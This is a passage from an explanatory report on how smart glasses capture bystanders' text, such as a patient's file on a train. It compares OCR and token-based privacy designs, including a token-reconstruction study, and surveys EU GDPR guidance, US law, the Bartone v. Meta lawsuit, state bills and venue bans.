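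Text recognition no longer has to happen on a server. But both Meta systems still send the recognised text to one, so they protect small print in the picture but not in the transcript. Error correction on GLIMPSE's server could even make a partly garbled transcript of a medical file easier to understand.

Shenoy and colleagues report that Lumos, which crops photos before OCR, typically keeps about a ninth of the photo. They also report that cropping reduced the picture by only 25% on average in a test where it kept 99% of the wanted words. If that average is typical of everyday use, much of the background text still reaches OCR.

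A more private design would read the notice on the phone, translate it there and delete everything else. For harder questions, the phone could send only the lines the wearer pointed at, after masking names and numbers. Text is easier to filter than a picture, because software can look for the format of a card number or a date of birth. But the filter would still have to recognise a diagnosis, and the phone would have to work out which lines the question was about.

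### What SAGE protects

A vision-language model can also be split between two devices. The glasses convert the picture into visual tokens, and a phone or server runs the language model that answers the question. *SAGE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built for Mentra Live glasses that alters the tokens before sending them.

The glasses first shrink the picture and run the vision encoder, the part of the model that produces the tokens. A small learned transform from an earlier system then changes the tokens so that personal information is harder to infer but ordinary questions can still be answered. Finally, the glasses compress each token from 2,048 numbers to 256 before sending it. The original picture and the unaltered tokens never leave the glasses.

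SAGE protects against whoever controls the receiving device, such as a company or an intruder on its server. To measure this protection, Li and colleagues asked the language model about the location, income, sex and interests of the person who posted each picture online. They used 617 test pictures in each of three random splits. The earlier system in the table uses the same transform with a sharper picture.

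| Measure | No protection | Earlier system | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions answered correctly | 59.3% | 60.8% | 52.1% |
| Replies containing the exact private detail | 36.7% | 11.0% | 10.9% |
| Private details inferred correctly, by looser rules | 48.2% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| Processing time on the glasses | Not measured | 16.0 seconds | 9.7 seconds |
| Peak memory | Not measured | 766 MiB | 740 MiB |
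| Temperature rise | Not measured | 8.0 °C | 6.2 °C |
| Data sent per picture | 230 KB | 230 KB | 7.9 KB |

The transform greatly reduced exact disclosures, but under the looser scoring rules the model still got more than a third of the private details right. Some of those answers were probably guesses, because the question about sex had only two options. The delay for the wearer is also long. The glasses need almost ten seconds before the language model can begin its answer, while Lumos completed the whole process in about five. Li and colleagues measured answer quality on computers other than the glasses, so the accuracy and delay figures come from separate tests.

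SAGE was not designed to hide a bystander's text. Its private questions are about the person who posted the picture, whose position is closer to the wearer's than to that of the patient named on the laptop. More than a quarter of the benchmark's records come from collections that test reading, where text counts as useful information that the tokens should preserve. The tokens could therefore preserve a patient's name as well.

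Shrinking the picture may protect the patient more than the transform does. SAGE reduces each picture to at most 28,224 pixels, the equivalent of a 168-by-168 square. If the glasses did this to a whole wide-angle photo, text on the neighbour's laptop would be less than half a pixel tall. The notice would probably be illegible too. To translate it, the glasses would have to crop the photo before shrinking it, and the laptop might fall inside the crop.

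### Are visual tokens safer than pictures?

Visual tokens look safer to send than a photo because anyone who opens the file sees only numbers. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (June 2026) tests whether an attacker who obtains the tokens can turn them back into a readable picture.

The researchers made artificial document pages, each showing a five-character access code. They trained a decoder to reconstruct pages from a model's tokens, then used other software to find the code in the reconstruction and read it. The test pages had codes that did not appear in the training pages. The attack worked on two models that feed patches of the picture almost directly into the language model, but not on models with a separate vision encoder:

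| Model | Separate vision encoder | Codes recovered, first test | Codes recovered, larger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | No | 21 of 24 | 42 of 48 |
| Fuyu | No | 22 of 24 | 46 of 48 |
| Qwen3-VL | Yes | 0 of 24 | 0 of 48 |
| InternVL | Yes | 0 of 24 | 0 of 48 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Yes | Not tested | 0 of 48 |

An encoder combines and compresses visual information, which removes much of the fine detail the decoder needs to redraw a letter. With encoder-based models, the attack could still find where the code was on almost every page.

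In Gemma 4, the attack's success depended mainly on how finely the tokens divided the page. Merging the grid of tokens from 12 by 22 to 6 by 11 prevented the attack from recovering any codes. With the full grid kept but each token reduced from 3,840 numbers to 1,152, the attack still recovered 16 of 24. Adding random noise left 18 recoverable and heavily rounding the numbers left 19, though both are common ideas for protecting data.

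The Gemma result may not apply to SAGE, because SAGE's main model has a vision encoder and its tokens also pass through the protective transform. But SAGE shortens and rounds its tokens without merging them, and Li and colleagues tested only direct questions to the language model, so trying to rebuild the picture from SAGE's packets would be a useful next test.

The zero recoveries from encoder-based models are less reassuring than they look. A result of 0 of 48 is statistically compatible with a true recovery rate of up to about 6%, and all the attacks belonged to one family, which tries to redraw the page. Whoever runs the language model can more simply ask it what the page says. Qwen3-VL-8B transcribed most of the evidence in Shi's test even though it has a vision encoder, so its tokens must carry the text in a form that its own language model can use. An intruder who stole the tokens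 could give them to a downloaded copy of the model and ask the same question.

The high recovery rates for the other two models may not carry over to glasses either. A code is short and stands apart from other text. A printed line of 66 characters would put three characters in each of the 22 columns of tokens, and the researchers' explanation implies that letters would then start to merge. The decoder worked to some extent on 22 pictures of real receipts, invoices and bills, but the evidence is mainly the recovered layout and an occasional readable word. None of the tests used background documents photographed by a wearer.

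Tokens can also remain after the picture is deleted. Servers often keep a model's intermediate calculations so that it can answer follow-up questions faster, and the researchers partly reconstructed pictures from the calculations stored by Gemma 4. A company that promises to delete a photo after answering would need to delete these calculations too.

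## How data protection authorities apply the law to smart glasses

Whether a company has to delete a photo, the text its software extracted and any remaining intermediate results depends on who is legally responsible for them. In the EU, the main binding rules are in the GDPR, as the courts interpret it. The GDPR covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, including a patient's name and diagnosis on a laptop screen, even if the patient is nowhere near the camera.

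The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), adopted on 13 October, is their main common guidance on how data protection law applies to these devices. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers to meet GDPR*, notes that the statement names no manufacturer and binds no specific company. But the same authorities enforce the GDPR, so a company that ignores the statement is taking a risk.

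The Board's account of the risks and of who is responsible is mainly about people whom the glasses film or overhear. It doesn't discuss papers or screens, except to warn that glasses at work may threaten trade secrets and other confidential information, so applying the guidance to a patient's file takes some inference.

### When the wearer is exempt

The Board gives two examples of purely personal activity, which the GDPR's household exemption covers: sharing a photo or video only with a relative or friend, and using the glasses for "personal translation in a private context". A wearer on a train who uses the glasses to understand a notice is probably exempt, even if a neighbour's laptop is in the frame.

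There is some doubt because a train is a public place. The Board contrasts personal activity with professional or commercial activity, so "private context" probably refers to the wearer's reasons rather than the location. However, the Board also wants the exemption read narrowly and cites the 2014 *Ryneš* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice decided that a homeowner whose security camera also recorded the public street could not rely on the exemption. One photo of a notice is very different from continuous recording of a street, but glasses that photographed their surroundings every few seconds and kept a record would be much closer to it.

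The exemption ends when the wearer posts the picture on a public social media account or uses the glasses for official, professional or political purposes. The wearer then becomes a controller, alone or jointly with a company, and must meet all the GDPR's obligations. This probably affects blind employees who use the glasses to read documents at work. The Board recognises help for disabled people as a benefit of the technology, but its list of exempt uses does not include assistance at work. The employer would probably be a controller too, which is another reason for employers to provide a secure tool rather than leave employees to find their own.

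A wearer who is exempt from data protection law can still break other laws, and the EDPB mentions criminal, civil and labour law in its summary of the statement. It also published a digital sociologist's study showing that people sometimes use the glasses to monitor one another and to handle evidence. Someone in a dispute with a partner or a landlord, for example, might well want to photograph a letter. The study does not necessarily represent the Board's position.

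Three weeks earlier, Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, who work together as the DSK, had warned wearers that they are liable when they film other people, according to heise online's *DSGVO-Falle Smart Glasses* (2026). Their warning differs from the Board's statement mainly in emphasis, because filming strangers is much harder to defend as a household activity than translating a sign.

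### Why the provider is responsible

The exemption protects only the wearer. The GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means of processing personal data, and a company that decides why and how to process the data is a controller. The Board's main example is an AI provider that answers a question about the wearer's surroundings by analysing a picture that shows other people.

The company decides most of what happens after the wearer asks a question. In Meta's Lumos design, for instance, engineers decided how much of the photo to crop, to run OCR on every request, and to send the recognised text to a server. Even if a company never wanted the neighbour's file, it built a system that reads whatever is in the frame. The definition of personal data doesn't depend on whether the person is in the picture, so the Board's reasoning about people who appear in a photo should also apply to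 a patient whose name appears in one.

If the phone reads the file and translates the notice on the device, sending nothing to the company, the company may not be processing any personal data. If the wearer is also exempt, the GDPR might not apply to anyone for that capture. The patient would then be safer from the company but would have no claim under the GDPR if the phone kept a searchable copy. In March 2026, the DSK's *Digital Fitness Check* recommended amending the GDPR to place more responsibility on manufacturers. This proposal, not yet adopted, could help close the gap.

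The table applies these rules to the train, assuming that it is in the EU:

| Person or organisation | Likely position under the GDPR | Where this comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Wearer translating the notice for personal use | Exempt | The Board's example, with some doubt about public places |
| Wearer using the glasses for work, or posting the photo publicly | Controller or joint controller | The Board's statement |
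| Company analysing the photo on its servers | Controller, alone or jointly | The Board's statement for people in the photo; inference for the file |
| Hospital employee with the laptop | Has rights over their own image | The GDPR's general rules |
| Hospital | Controller of the file, with a duty to keep it secure | The GDPR's general rules |
| Patient | Has rights over the captured name and diagnosis | Inference from the GDPR's general rules |

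### Telling people about the capture

According to the Board, a company that is a controller should not rely on wearers to tell other people about the processing. Google's terms require wearers to get permission before recording, and Meta advises them to switch the glasses off in places such as a doctor's office. By the Board's reasoning, neither measure is enough to meet the company's own duty to inform people.

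SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026) quotes the Board's more detailed recommendations. The Board considers privacy notices inadequate for strangers because the company has no relationship with them. It suggests lights that are visible in many conditions, shutter sounds, spoken commands, opt-in phone alerts and frames that look less like ordinary glasses. It also says that these signals should be difficult to disable and that the glasses should not be able to record while something covers the indicator.

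The recommendations are hard to reconcile with Meta's policy of leaving the light off when the glasses take a picture only to answer a question. Google appears to have the same policy. The Board is concerned about any processing that bystanders don't know about, including AI analysis of a picture that the wearer never saves. CNIL has already criticised indicator lights for their limited range and their absence during certain uses.

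Hamburg's data protection authority in Germany tested Ray-Ban Meta glasses for a report published on 10 September 2026. It found the recording light essentially invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight, according to PPC Land. Certain stickers and paints blocked the light without triggering the safeguard that should disable the camera. The glasses also checked for a covered light only at the start of a video, so a wearer could cover it a moment later and keep recording.

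*Smart Classes im Krankenhaus*, hospital guidance from TLfDI, the data protection authority of the German state of Thuringia, explains that a white light on smart glasses shows only that the camera is in use. People cannot learn from the light why the camera is in use, what kinds of data are involved or which other companies will receive them, though the GDPR may require that they be told all of this. In a study by the German campaign group HateAid, 61% of adults did not recognise the light as a recording signal, according to Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage to Train*.

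### Legal basis

The GDPR requires a controller to have one of six legal bases for processing personal data, and three could plausibly apply to smart glasses. The first, a contract, can cover the wearer's own data, but other people whose data the glasses capture, such as a neighbour or a patient, have no contract with the company.

Consent is also unlikely to provide a legal basis. The Board considers it difficult to obtain valid consent from people with whom the company has no relationship, and it rejects consent obtained after the recording. A wearer therefore couldn't rely on asking the hospital employee for consent afterwards, and the employee couldn't consent for the patient in any case.

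The remaining basis is legitimate interests. The company must have a genuine interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people affected must not outweigh it. Translating a notice is a genuine service, but reading the laptop contributes nothing to the translation, so sending the full picture might fail the necessity test if a cropped image would work as well.

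Companies can reasonably reply that their software often can't tell which text the wearer means, and that a tight crop may cut off half of that text. Lumos had to keep most of the picture to avoid losing words the wearer wanted. A regulator would have to decide how many failed translations a company must accept to protect the people around the wearer.

Using the picture afterwards to train AI is harder to justify. The Board doubts that companies can satisfy the balancing test for training, since bystanders would not expect this use and may not know the picture was taken. It takes the same view of other commercial uses that go beyond the service the wearer requested. The controller must also ensure that any new purpose is compatible with the original one. Meta trains its AI on photos that wearers share with the assistant, so it would need a strong answer to these objections in Europe. Google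 avoids most of these objections by promising not to train on pictures sent with questions.

EU rules on electronic communications add a separate consent requirement. CNIL explains in its compendium of the G7 authorities' positions that smart glasses count as "terminal equipment", so companies generally need consent to store or access information on them. This gives the wearer some control over the device but doesn't protect a neighbour whose screen the glasses capture.

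### Health data

Article 9 of the GDPR gives health data further protection by prohibiting their processing unless an exception applies. Legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions. Two that are listed cover explicit consent and information that people have clearly made public themselves. Neither applies when smart glasses read a patient's file that a hospital employee has opened on a train, because the patient has not explicitly consented or made the information public.

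It is unclear how strictly the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to accidental captures. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court of Justice decided that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set if even one item is sensitive and no exception applies. Taken literally, this could make it unlawful for a company to process an entire photo because a diagnosis was legible in one corner.

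Regulators have been more lenient with ordinary video. The EDPB's statement on smart glasses cites its 2019 guidelines on video devices, under which footage of someone using a wheelchair is not automatically health data. Otherwise, almost any street scene could fall under Article 9.

That leniency makes less sense for text, because a patient's file states the medical condition that a wheelchair only suggests. A company could still argue that it did not use the diagnosis. This would be fairly convincing if the glasses discarded the background unread, but much less so if OCR had already turned the diagnosis into a searchable record on the company's server.

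### Data minimisation

The principle of data minimisation limits a controller to the data it needs for its purpose. The G7 compendium notes that several jurisdictions prohibit companies from collecting and storing data "just in case". Lumos runs OCR on every request to save time, which is hard to justify under this principle. A regulator might not accept faster answers as sufficient reason to read text on someone else's screen.

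Continuous sensing is a bigger challenge because the product depends on keeping material that may be useful later. A company could say that the wearer requested a service that remembers everything. If regulators accepted such a broad purpose, minimisation would hardly limit the product. In September 2024 the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, accepted a related app into its sandbox, a free support programme for companies that use personal data in new ways. The app runs on smart glasses and reminds users about tasks and objects around the house. Admission does not mean that the ICO has declared the app lawful. A record of the user's own home is also much easier to defend than a record of a public place such as a train carriage.

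The GDPR also requires controllers to build data protection, including minimisation, into their products, taking account of cost and the state of the art. As cropping, redaction and on-device OCR improve, companies will find it harder to justify leaving them out. But there appears to be no official standard for how much sensitive text a filter must catch, so it is unclear whether a regulator would consider EgoVeil's recall of 84% adequate.

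Japan's privacy regulator has considered advertising screens that photograph people's faces, estimate their age or gender, and show them matching advertisements. According to the compendium, the regulator requires the business's stated purpose to cover this use of the estimates, even if the business deletes the photos immediately. The same logic should apply when an assistant extracts words from a photographed document and then deletes the photo, though the Japanese guidance does not address this case.

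### Rights over an unknown capture

The GDPR gives people the right to see the data a company holds about them, correct errors and, in many situations, have the data erased. The compendium cites a 2014 warning from EU regulators that people can't exercise these rights over data they don't know about. Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, the managing director of HateAid, made a similar point about filming, telling Soares that finding out about it is "the first hurdle". The patient is even less likely to find out, because they were not there to notice the glasses.

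The company may have a duty to tell the patient, because the GDPR generally requires controllers to inform people whose data they obtain from another source. There is an exception when this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Europrivacy reports that the EDPB allows for this exception in its guidelines on web scraping, the automated collection of material from websites. A company with a photo of a stranger's file could make the same argument, especially as tracking down the patient would require it to read the file more closely.

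Suppose the patient learned of the capture and asked the company for a copy. The company would probably have stored the picture under the wearer's account, with nothing to connect it to the patient. The GDPR doesn't require a controller to collect extra information just to identify someone who makes a request. A text transcript, the riskiest form of storage, would make the request easier to answer because the company could more easily search it for the patient's name.

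The hospital may be the patient's most practical protection, since it has to keep the file secure and knows whose file it is. It could require privacy filters or forbid employees from opening files on trains. If it learned of a serious exposure, it might have to notify the regulator and the patient, but it would depend on an employee to notice the glasses and report them.

The compendium also mentions an older idea called "sticky policies", which attach privacy rules to the data itself. A visible code like the one in the ScreenTag experiments could attach such rules to documents and screens.

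### Positions outside the Board

The compendium collects positions from different authorities, some of them more than ten years old, and does not set out a joint policy. CNIL published it during France's 2026 presidency of the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities, which met in Paris on 25 and 26 June. Two of its older recommendations are still useful for assistants that read text. Canada's regulator, in guidance on smart devices, advised people to prefer products with physical camera covers. The Berlin Group, an international working group of privacy regulators and experts, suggested in 2015 that small devices should broadcast a signal that reveals their presence. It also thought that employees should be free to refuse wearable devices at work.

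On 16 June 2026, the Berlin Group published its *Working Paper on Extended Reality*. The EDPB cites the paper to support its own concerns about recording, live streaming and sharing footage online.

The ICO wrote to Meta after the Swedish newspapers' investigation, but no finding that Meta broke the law appears to be public. The ICO's general guidance on connected devices requires companies to tell users if they will use recordings to improve AI. This again informs the wearer rather than the person whose document is in the picture.

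Australia's digital regulators examined privacy in a working paper on immersive technologies, DP-REG's *Examination of technology* (2025). By October 2026, *Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns* (Kimery, 2026) included Australia among the places moving from warnings towards restrictions.

European authorities differ in how firmly they discourage the glasses. Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, says that selling and owning them is generally legal but that using them to record identifiable people is subject to the GDPR. Latvia's authority holds that recording in public with smart glasses is not prohibited, according to Noerr's *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces*. Poland's UODO advises wearers not to leave the camera, microphone or AI features on without a purpose, which is hard advice to follow with an always-on assistant.

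The Dutch data protection authority has gone furthest. Soares reports that on 19 November 2026, after examining six models, it advised consumers, for now, not to buy AI camera glasses for general use.

Court cases could produce binding decisions sooner than new legislation. On 26 November, Dutch consumer and digital rights groups asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's AI glasses and stop Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. They expect a ruling by 24 December. In Germany, the federation of consumer organisations has sued Ray-Ban for failing to tell buyers that using the glasses in public can breach privacy law.

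Industry groups favour better design and information over bans. Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), a guide from Germany's digital industry association, distinguishes between capturing data, processing them for a function and storing them. It argues that regulators should look at what a device does rather than single out glasses, because cars, drones and household robots also need to sense their surroundings.

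Reading a sign and immediately discarding the picture is less intrusive than keeping it, but the GDPR covers collection and brief use as well as storage. The software can also keep the text or repeat it in an answer after the picture is gone. Public opinion is mixed. Bitkom's own survey found that 43% of people in Germany aged 16 and over had used smart glasses or would like to, while 76% did not want others to record them with such glasses.

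### Calls for a common EU position

Belgium, France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands want a common EU approach to smart glasses. According to Soares, they cited facial recognition, gaps in the protection of bystanders and new forms of violence against women. Soares does not list captured text among the risks.

Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, responded at a meeting of EU ministers in the week of 30 November 2026. She acknowledged the need for safeguards but expressed confidence in the existing rules. She also said that the glasses' benefits for medicine and disabled people do not exempt them from EU law.

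That confidence is partly justified for text, because the GDPR already covers a patient's file and has strict rules on minimisation and health data. The rules are weaker in practice because the wearer is often exempt, the patient doesn't know about the capture, and the guidance focuses on people in front of the camera. A common position could address some of this without new legislation, for example by stating that companies must protect documents in the background as well as faces.

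### Proposed GDPR changes on AI training

Some governments want more protection from smart glasses, but the EU is considering changes to the GDPR that would make AI training easier to justify. In October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on a package of changes known as the data omnibus. The Council's text would explicitly recognise legitimate interests as a legal basis for training AI. It would also drop an unconditional right to object that the Commission had proposed.

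People don't have that unconditional right against AI training today, so its removal from the draft would leave the existing right to object in place:

| | Legitimate interests as a basis for AI training | Right to object |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR today | Possible, subject to the balancing test | The person gives reasons, and the company may continue if it has compelling grounds |
| Commission's proposal | Explicitly recognised | Unconditional |
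| Council's position, October 2026 | Explicitly recognised | As today |

The argument for the changes is that they would give companies clearer and more uniform rules. Regulators already accept that legitimate interests can sometimes justify AI training, so the new wording would partly confirm current practice. The DSK (2026) also supports specific rules for AI that allow innovation while protecting people. But it wants the GDPR's central provisions to stay unchanged, including Article 6, which lists the legal bases for processing personal data.

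Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that the Council's version would reduce people's control over their data. People would have to justify their objections, and companies could keep training in the meantime. Sardeli also doubts that bystanders can opt out in practice, because they would have to notice the recording and approach the wearer. Explicit recognition could also weaken the EDPB's warning about training on pictures from smart glasses, since companies would have a new provision to cite in disputes with regulators.

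Even an unconditional right to object would be of little use to the patient on the train if they didn't know about the capture. The rules on health data matter more. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 included an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remain in AI training material despite a company's efforts to keep them out. The company would have to remove any such data it found or, if removal took disproportionate effort, prevent them from appearing in the model's answers. If the final law includes this exception, a company that accidentally trained on a patient's file would have a much stronger defence than it has now. The Council's position is not yet law, and the European Parliament also has to agree to any changes.

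## United States law, local bans and the case for existing rules

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR. Built In's *Smart Glasses Are the Next Big Thing in AI* describes the rules for smart glasses as a patchwork of older laws on recording, wiretapping and biometric data, which differ from state to state. Lawmakers wrote most of these laws to protect conversations, faces and bodies, so few of them apply when glasses capture text. This could happen on a train, if a wearer asks for a translation of a notice and the glasses also capture a patient's file on a neighbour's laptop.

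### What triggers each law

| Kind of law | Trigger | Does a silent photo of someone else's screen or paper qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric privacy | Collecting a faceprint, voiceprint or similar measurement | No |
| Wiretap | Recording a private conversation or intercepting a message in transit | Almost never |
| Voyeurism and hidden cameras | Filming intimate parts of the body, or filming in places such as changing rooms | Rarely, and only because of where the text is |
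| Trade secrets | Acquiring valuable secret business information by improper means | Sometimes, if deliberate |
| Health privacy | Disclosure by a healthcare provider, an insurer or their contractors | For the hospital, but not for the wearer or the glasses company |
| Consumer protection | Unfair or misleading business practices | Only if the company's own conduct is unfair or misleading |
| California's consumer privacy law | A large business collecting a Californian's personal information | Probably, for the company |
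| Privacy torts | A highly offensive intrusion into private matters, or wide publicity for them | Possibly for a private letter, but unlikely for a screen open on a train |

Illinois has the best-known biometric law, which requires written consent before companies collect a voiceprint or face scan. In a ruling unsealed in June 2026, a federal judge let an Illinois woman's claim against Meta continue because it was still in dispute whether the company had obtained her voice recordings in a way that could identify her, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*. A name on a medical file identifies the patient much more easily than a voice does, but it isn't a measurement of the body, and the Illinois law excludes even handwriting samples and signatures.

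Biometric privacy laws could also complicate the use of eye tracking to keep glasses from reading a neighbour's papers. LexisNexis' *Privacy Concerns about Smart Glasses Catch Legislators’ Eyes* (2026) cites attorney Joseph Lazzarotti, who argues that eye tracking in AI glasses could violate these laws. Glasses with this safeguard might therefore need the wearer's consent.

Wiretap laws mainly cover sound. Purdue Global Law School reports that 11 states require everyone in a private conversation to consent to a recording, and that no published court case in those states has dealt with smart glasses. Federal wiretap law also covers electronic messages, but courts have generally required the interception to happen during transmission, so a photo of an email already on the screen would probably not count as interception.

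Trade-secret law comes closer, because it protects information whether it is spoken or written. In *duPont v. Christopher* (1970), a federal appeals court decided that photographing an unfinished chemical plant from an aeroplane could be an improper way to learn a trade secret, even if the plane was flying lawfully. Someone who uses glasses to copy a competitor's confidential slide could face a similar claim. But the owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and opening it on a train may not be reasonable. An accidental capture would also be hard to call improper, and a patient's diagnosis seldom has the kind of commercial value this law protects.

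The main federal health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), protects a patient's file while the hospital has it. If an employee opens the file in public, the hospital could be held responsible, but HIPAA doesn't bind a passenger whose glasses read the file or the company that makes the glasses for consumers. If a nurse wears the glasses at work, sending a patient's chart to an outside company's server could be an unlawful disclosure by the hospital.

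California's Consumer Privacy Act is the state law most like the GDPR. It protects any resident of the state, so the patient wouldn't have to be Meta's customer, and it limits collection to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate for the business's purpose. Reading a stranger's file to translate a notice is hard to justify under that test. The right to deletion is weaker because it covers only information the business collected from the person who asks, and these glasses collected the patient's information from someone else's laptop. People can sue under the act only over certain data breaches, so the patient would depend on a regulator to take up the case.

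The privacy torts let people sue for damages. Opening someone's mail or going through their wallet can be an unlawful intrusion, but looking at something on open display in public usually isn't. The intrusion must also be intentional, which rules out most accidental captures. A second tort covers publicity for private facts, but a picture on a company's server hasn't been publicised in the ordinary sense.

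The Atlantic Council's *Smart glasses are the blind spot in US privacy law* criticises the test behind much of this law, which is whether a person had a "reasonable expectation of privacy". The think tank argues that the test, which dates from 1967, has weakened since. It could protect text even less as the glasses spread, because once everyone knows that a fellow passenger's glasses can read a screen, a court may find it less reasonable to expect the screen to stay private.

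### Bartone v. Meta

The main American lawsuit over the glasses began as a dispute about advertising. Gina Bartone of New Jersey and Mateo Canu of California sued Meta and Luxottica of America in federal court in California on 4 March 2026, days after the Swedish newspapers published their investigation of Sama. They allege that slogans such as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" misled buyers because Meta did not make clear enough that footage could go to its servers and that human reviewers could see it.

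*Smart Glasses and Privacy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, lists the claims in the original complaint, including false advertising, breaches of consumer law in California and New Jersey, fraud, negligent misrepresentation, breach of contract and unjust enrichment. The plaintiffs asked for damages on behalf of everyone who bought the glasses in the US, and for an injunction that could change how the companies sell and operate them.

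Captured text is a small part of the case. The complaint lists people "handling financial information" at home among the scenes that no reasonable buyer would expect a stranger to watch, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Fortune (2026) quotes. Fortune also gives, as background to the suit, reports that annotators saw card numbers and financial documents.

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 26 March, named 19 plaintiffs and ran to 180 pages. A further amended complaint on 31 August made a more important change, adding people who had never bought or worn the glasses but had been in front of them. *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026) quotes the later complaint's argument that even a bystander who agrees to be recorded cannot have consented to "the mass amalgamation of their data", because Meta made no effort to tell bystanders about storage or human review.

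Meta told Hong that it disagrees with the allegations and will fight them. Otherwise it repeated its earlier defence of human review and filtering. Barnes & Thornburg expect Meta to argue mainly that it disclosed the human review, since its terms and privacy policy mention it.

That defence works much better against buyers, who could at least have read the terms, than against bystanders. But bystanders can't claim that an advertisement misled them into buying something, so they need legal grounds that don't depend on a purchase. The patient on the train is in an even weaker position than the hospital employee, because the glasses recorded the employee in person and the patient only as words on a screen. The argument about people's data could be read to include those words, although the amended complaint, as quoted, concerns "visual recordings".

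By October, the court was handling a consolidated suit that included a proposed class of bystanders, according to Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders*. The court does not appear to have ruled publicly on whether that class can go ahead or any of the allegations are true.

Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* reports on a separate proposed class action, in which a user alleges that his glasses recorded several conversations although he had not said the trigger words. This allegation is also unproven. If either case forces Meta to hand over internal records, those records could provide the first reliable figures on accidental activation and on where the reviewed pictures came from.

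### State bills and laws

At least ten states considered bills in 2026 that mention AI glasses or smart glasses, mostly to keep them out of schools, according to LexisNexis. None of the four measures below appears to specifically regulate the reading of text.

| Measure | Status | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 42 | Unclear | Students' use of AI glasses in class |
| California SB 1130 | Vetoed on 30 September 2026 | Recording people without consent in private areas of businesses, and devices without a clear recording signal |
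| Louisiana HB 410, now Act 965 | In force since 1 August 2026 | Using glasses to record or transcribe a conversation without telling everyone in it |
| Pennsylvania HB 2603 | Approved by a House committee in October 2026 | Glasses without a visible recording signal, and identifying non-users from biometric data |

The most relevant definition is in the February version of the Utah Legislature's *School Cybersecurity Amendments* (2026). It defines AI glasses as eyewear that uses AI to "process, analyze, or interpret data" from its sensors in real or near-real time and gives the wearer information such as translations. That describes an assistant reading a page, whether or not it saves a recording. However, the bill uses the definition only to restrict students during classroom hours, and it places no duty on a company that has captured a classmate's paper.

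It is unclear whether Utah's HB 42 became law. LexisNexis reported in April that Utah had enacted it, but BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking service, lists a Senate committee hearing on 25 February as the last action. In March the governor signed a different bill containing cybersecurity standards for schools, so Utah may have adopted that part of HB 42 without the part about glasses.

California's SB 1130 would have made it a crime to use a wearable device to capture "sound or video of any other person" without explicit consent in parts of a business where that person reasonably expects privacy. That wording doesn't cover a laptop screen, and it is doubtful that it covers a single still picture of a person. CalMatters' *SB 1130* (2026) lists a maximum fine of $1,500 and possible jail time. From 2028, the bill would also have required a light, sound or other signal prominent enough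 to alert a reasonable person nearby.

The state Senate first passed the bill by 30 votes to 8. *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses* (Austin, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that its definition of a wearable recording device was too broad. He thought the definition could cover smartwatches and other common devices, and that the bill duplicated existing law. But he agreed that reports of invasive uses "demand a legislative response", according to *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules* (Sataua, 2026). His office would not say whether he would sign a narrower bill.

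The Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 965* (2026) restricts transcription of "in-person oral communication", not written text. It exempts people who record at home, at their own workplace or in their own vehicle, and anyone who isn't taking part in the conversation. It also exempts unintended background capture in public places, an exemption that would probably cover the wearer on the train even if the law applied to written text.

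Winning a case in Louisiana could also be difficult. The act requires a claimant to show actual damages from unlawful recording "and dissemination", so on a literal reading a person whose conversation was recorded but never shared would have no claim. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2026) summarises the requirement as recording "or" dissemination, but the act's wording takes precedence.

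Pennsylvania's bill applies to any wearable device that can record or transmit data, according to BGR's *New Law Would Require A Recording Light On All Smart Glasses*. This is broad enough to include glasses that send a picture to a server without saving it. But the light requirement applies to recording, so a court might still have to decide whether a picture taken to answer one question is a recording. Meta's newer glasses leave the light off when they take such a picture.

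### Bans in particular places

Institutions can act faster than legislatures by banning the glasses from their premises. A ban also protects papers and screens without anyone having to define which text is sensitive.

Courts have been among the first to ban smart glasses. New York's state courts bar visitors from wearing them. People who break a similar ban in Philadelphia's courts could face arrest, according to a news report cited in the G7 DPAs' compendium (2026). In the UK, TechRadar's *Forget Wetherspoons* reported in August 2026 that pubs, restaurants, theatres, private clubs and courtrooms had banned Meta's glasses. Campaigners there want to stop all sales.

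The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends that employers designate areas where nobody may record. It also warns that glasses can use AI to extract information from what the wearer sees and store it outside approved company systems, which makes it one of the few bodies to mention text, if indirectly. A ban on "recording" might not cover this, so an employer worried about client files would do better to ban any use of the camera or the assistant near them.

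The best evidence of enforcement comes from the exam cases in South Korea and Taiwan, where organisers voided candidates' results. Unlike pub staff, exam supervisors have a small room to watch and can impose a serious penalty. There appear to be no published figures on how many people courts, theatres or employers have stopped.

A venue can ask people to take suspicious glasses off, but some wearers have prescription lenses and cannot see properly without them. Courts can at least search people at the door, but a train operator could do so only at great expense, and its passengers have a good reason to want signs translated.

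### The case for using existing laws

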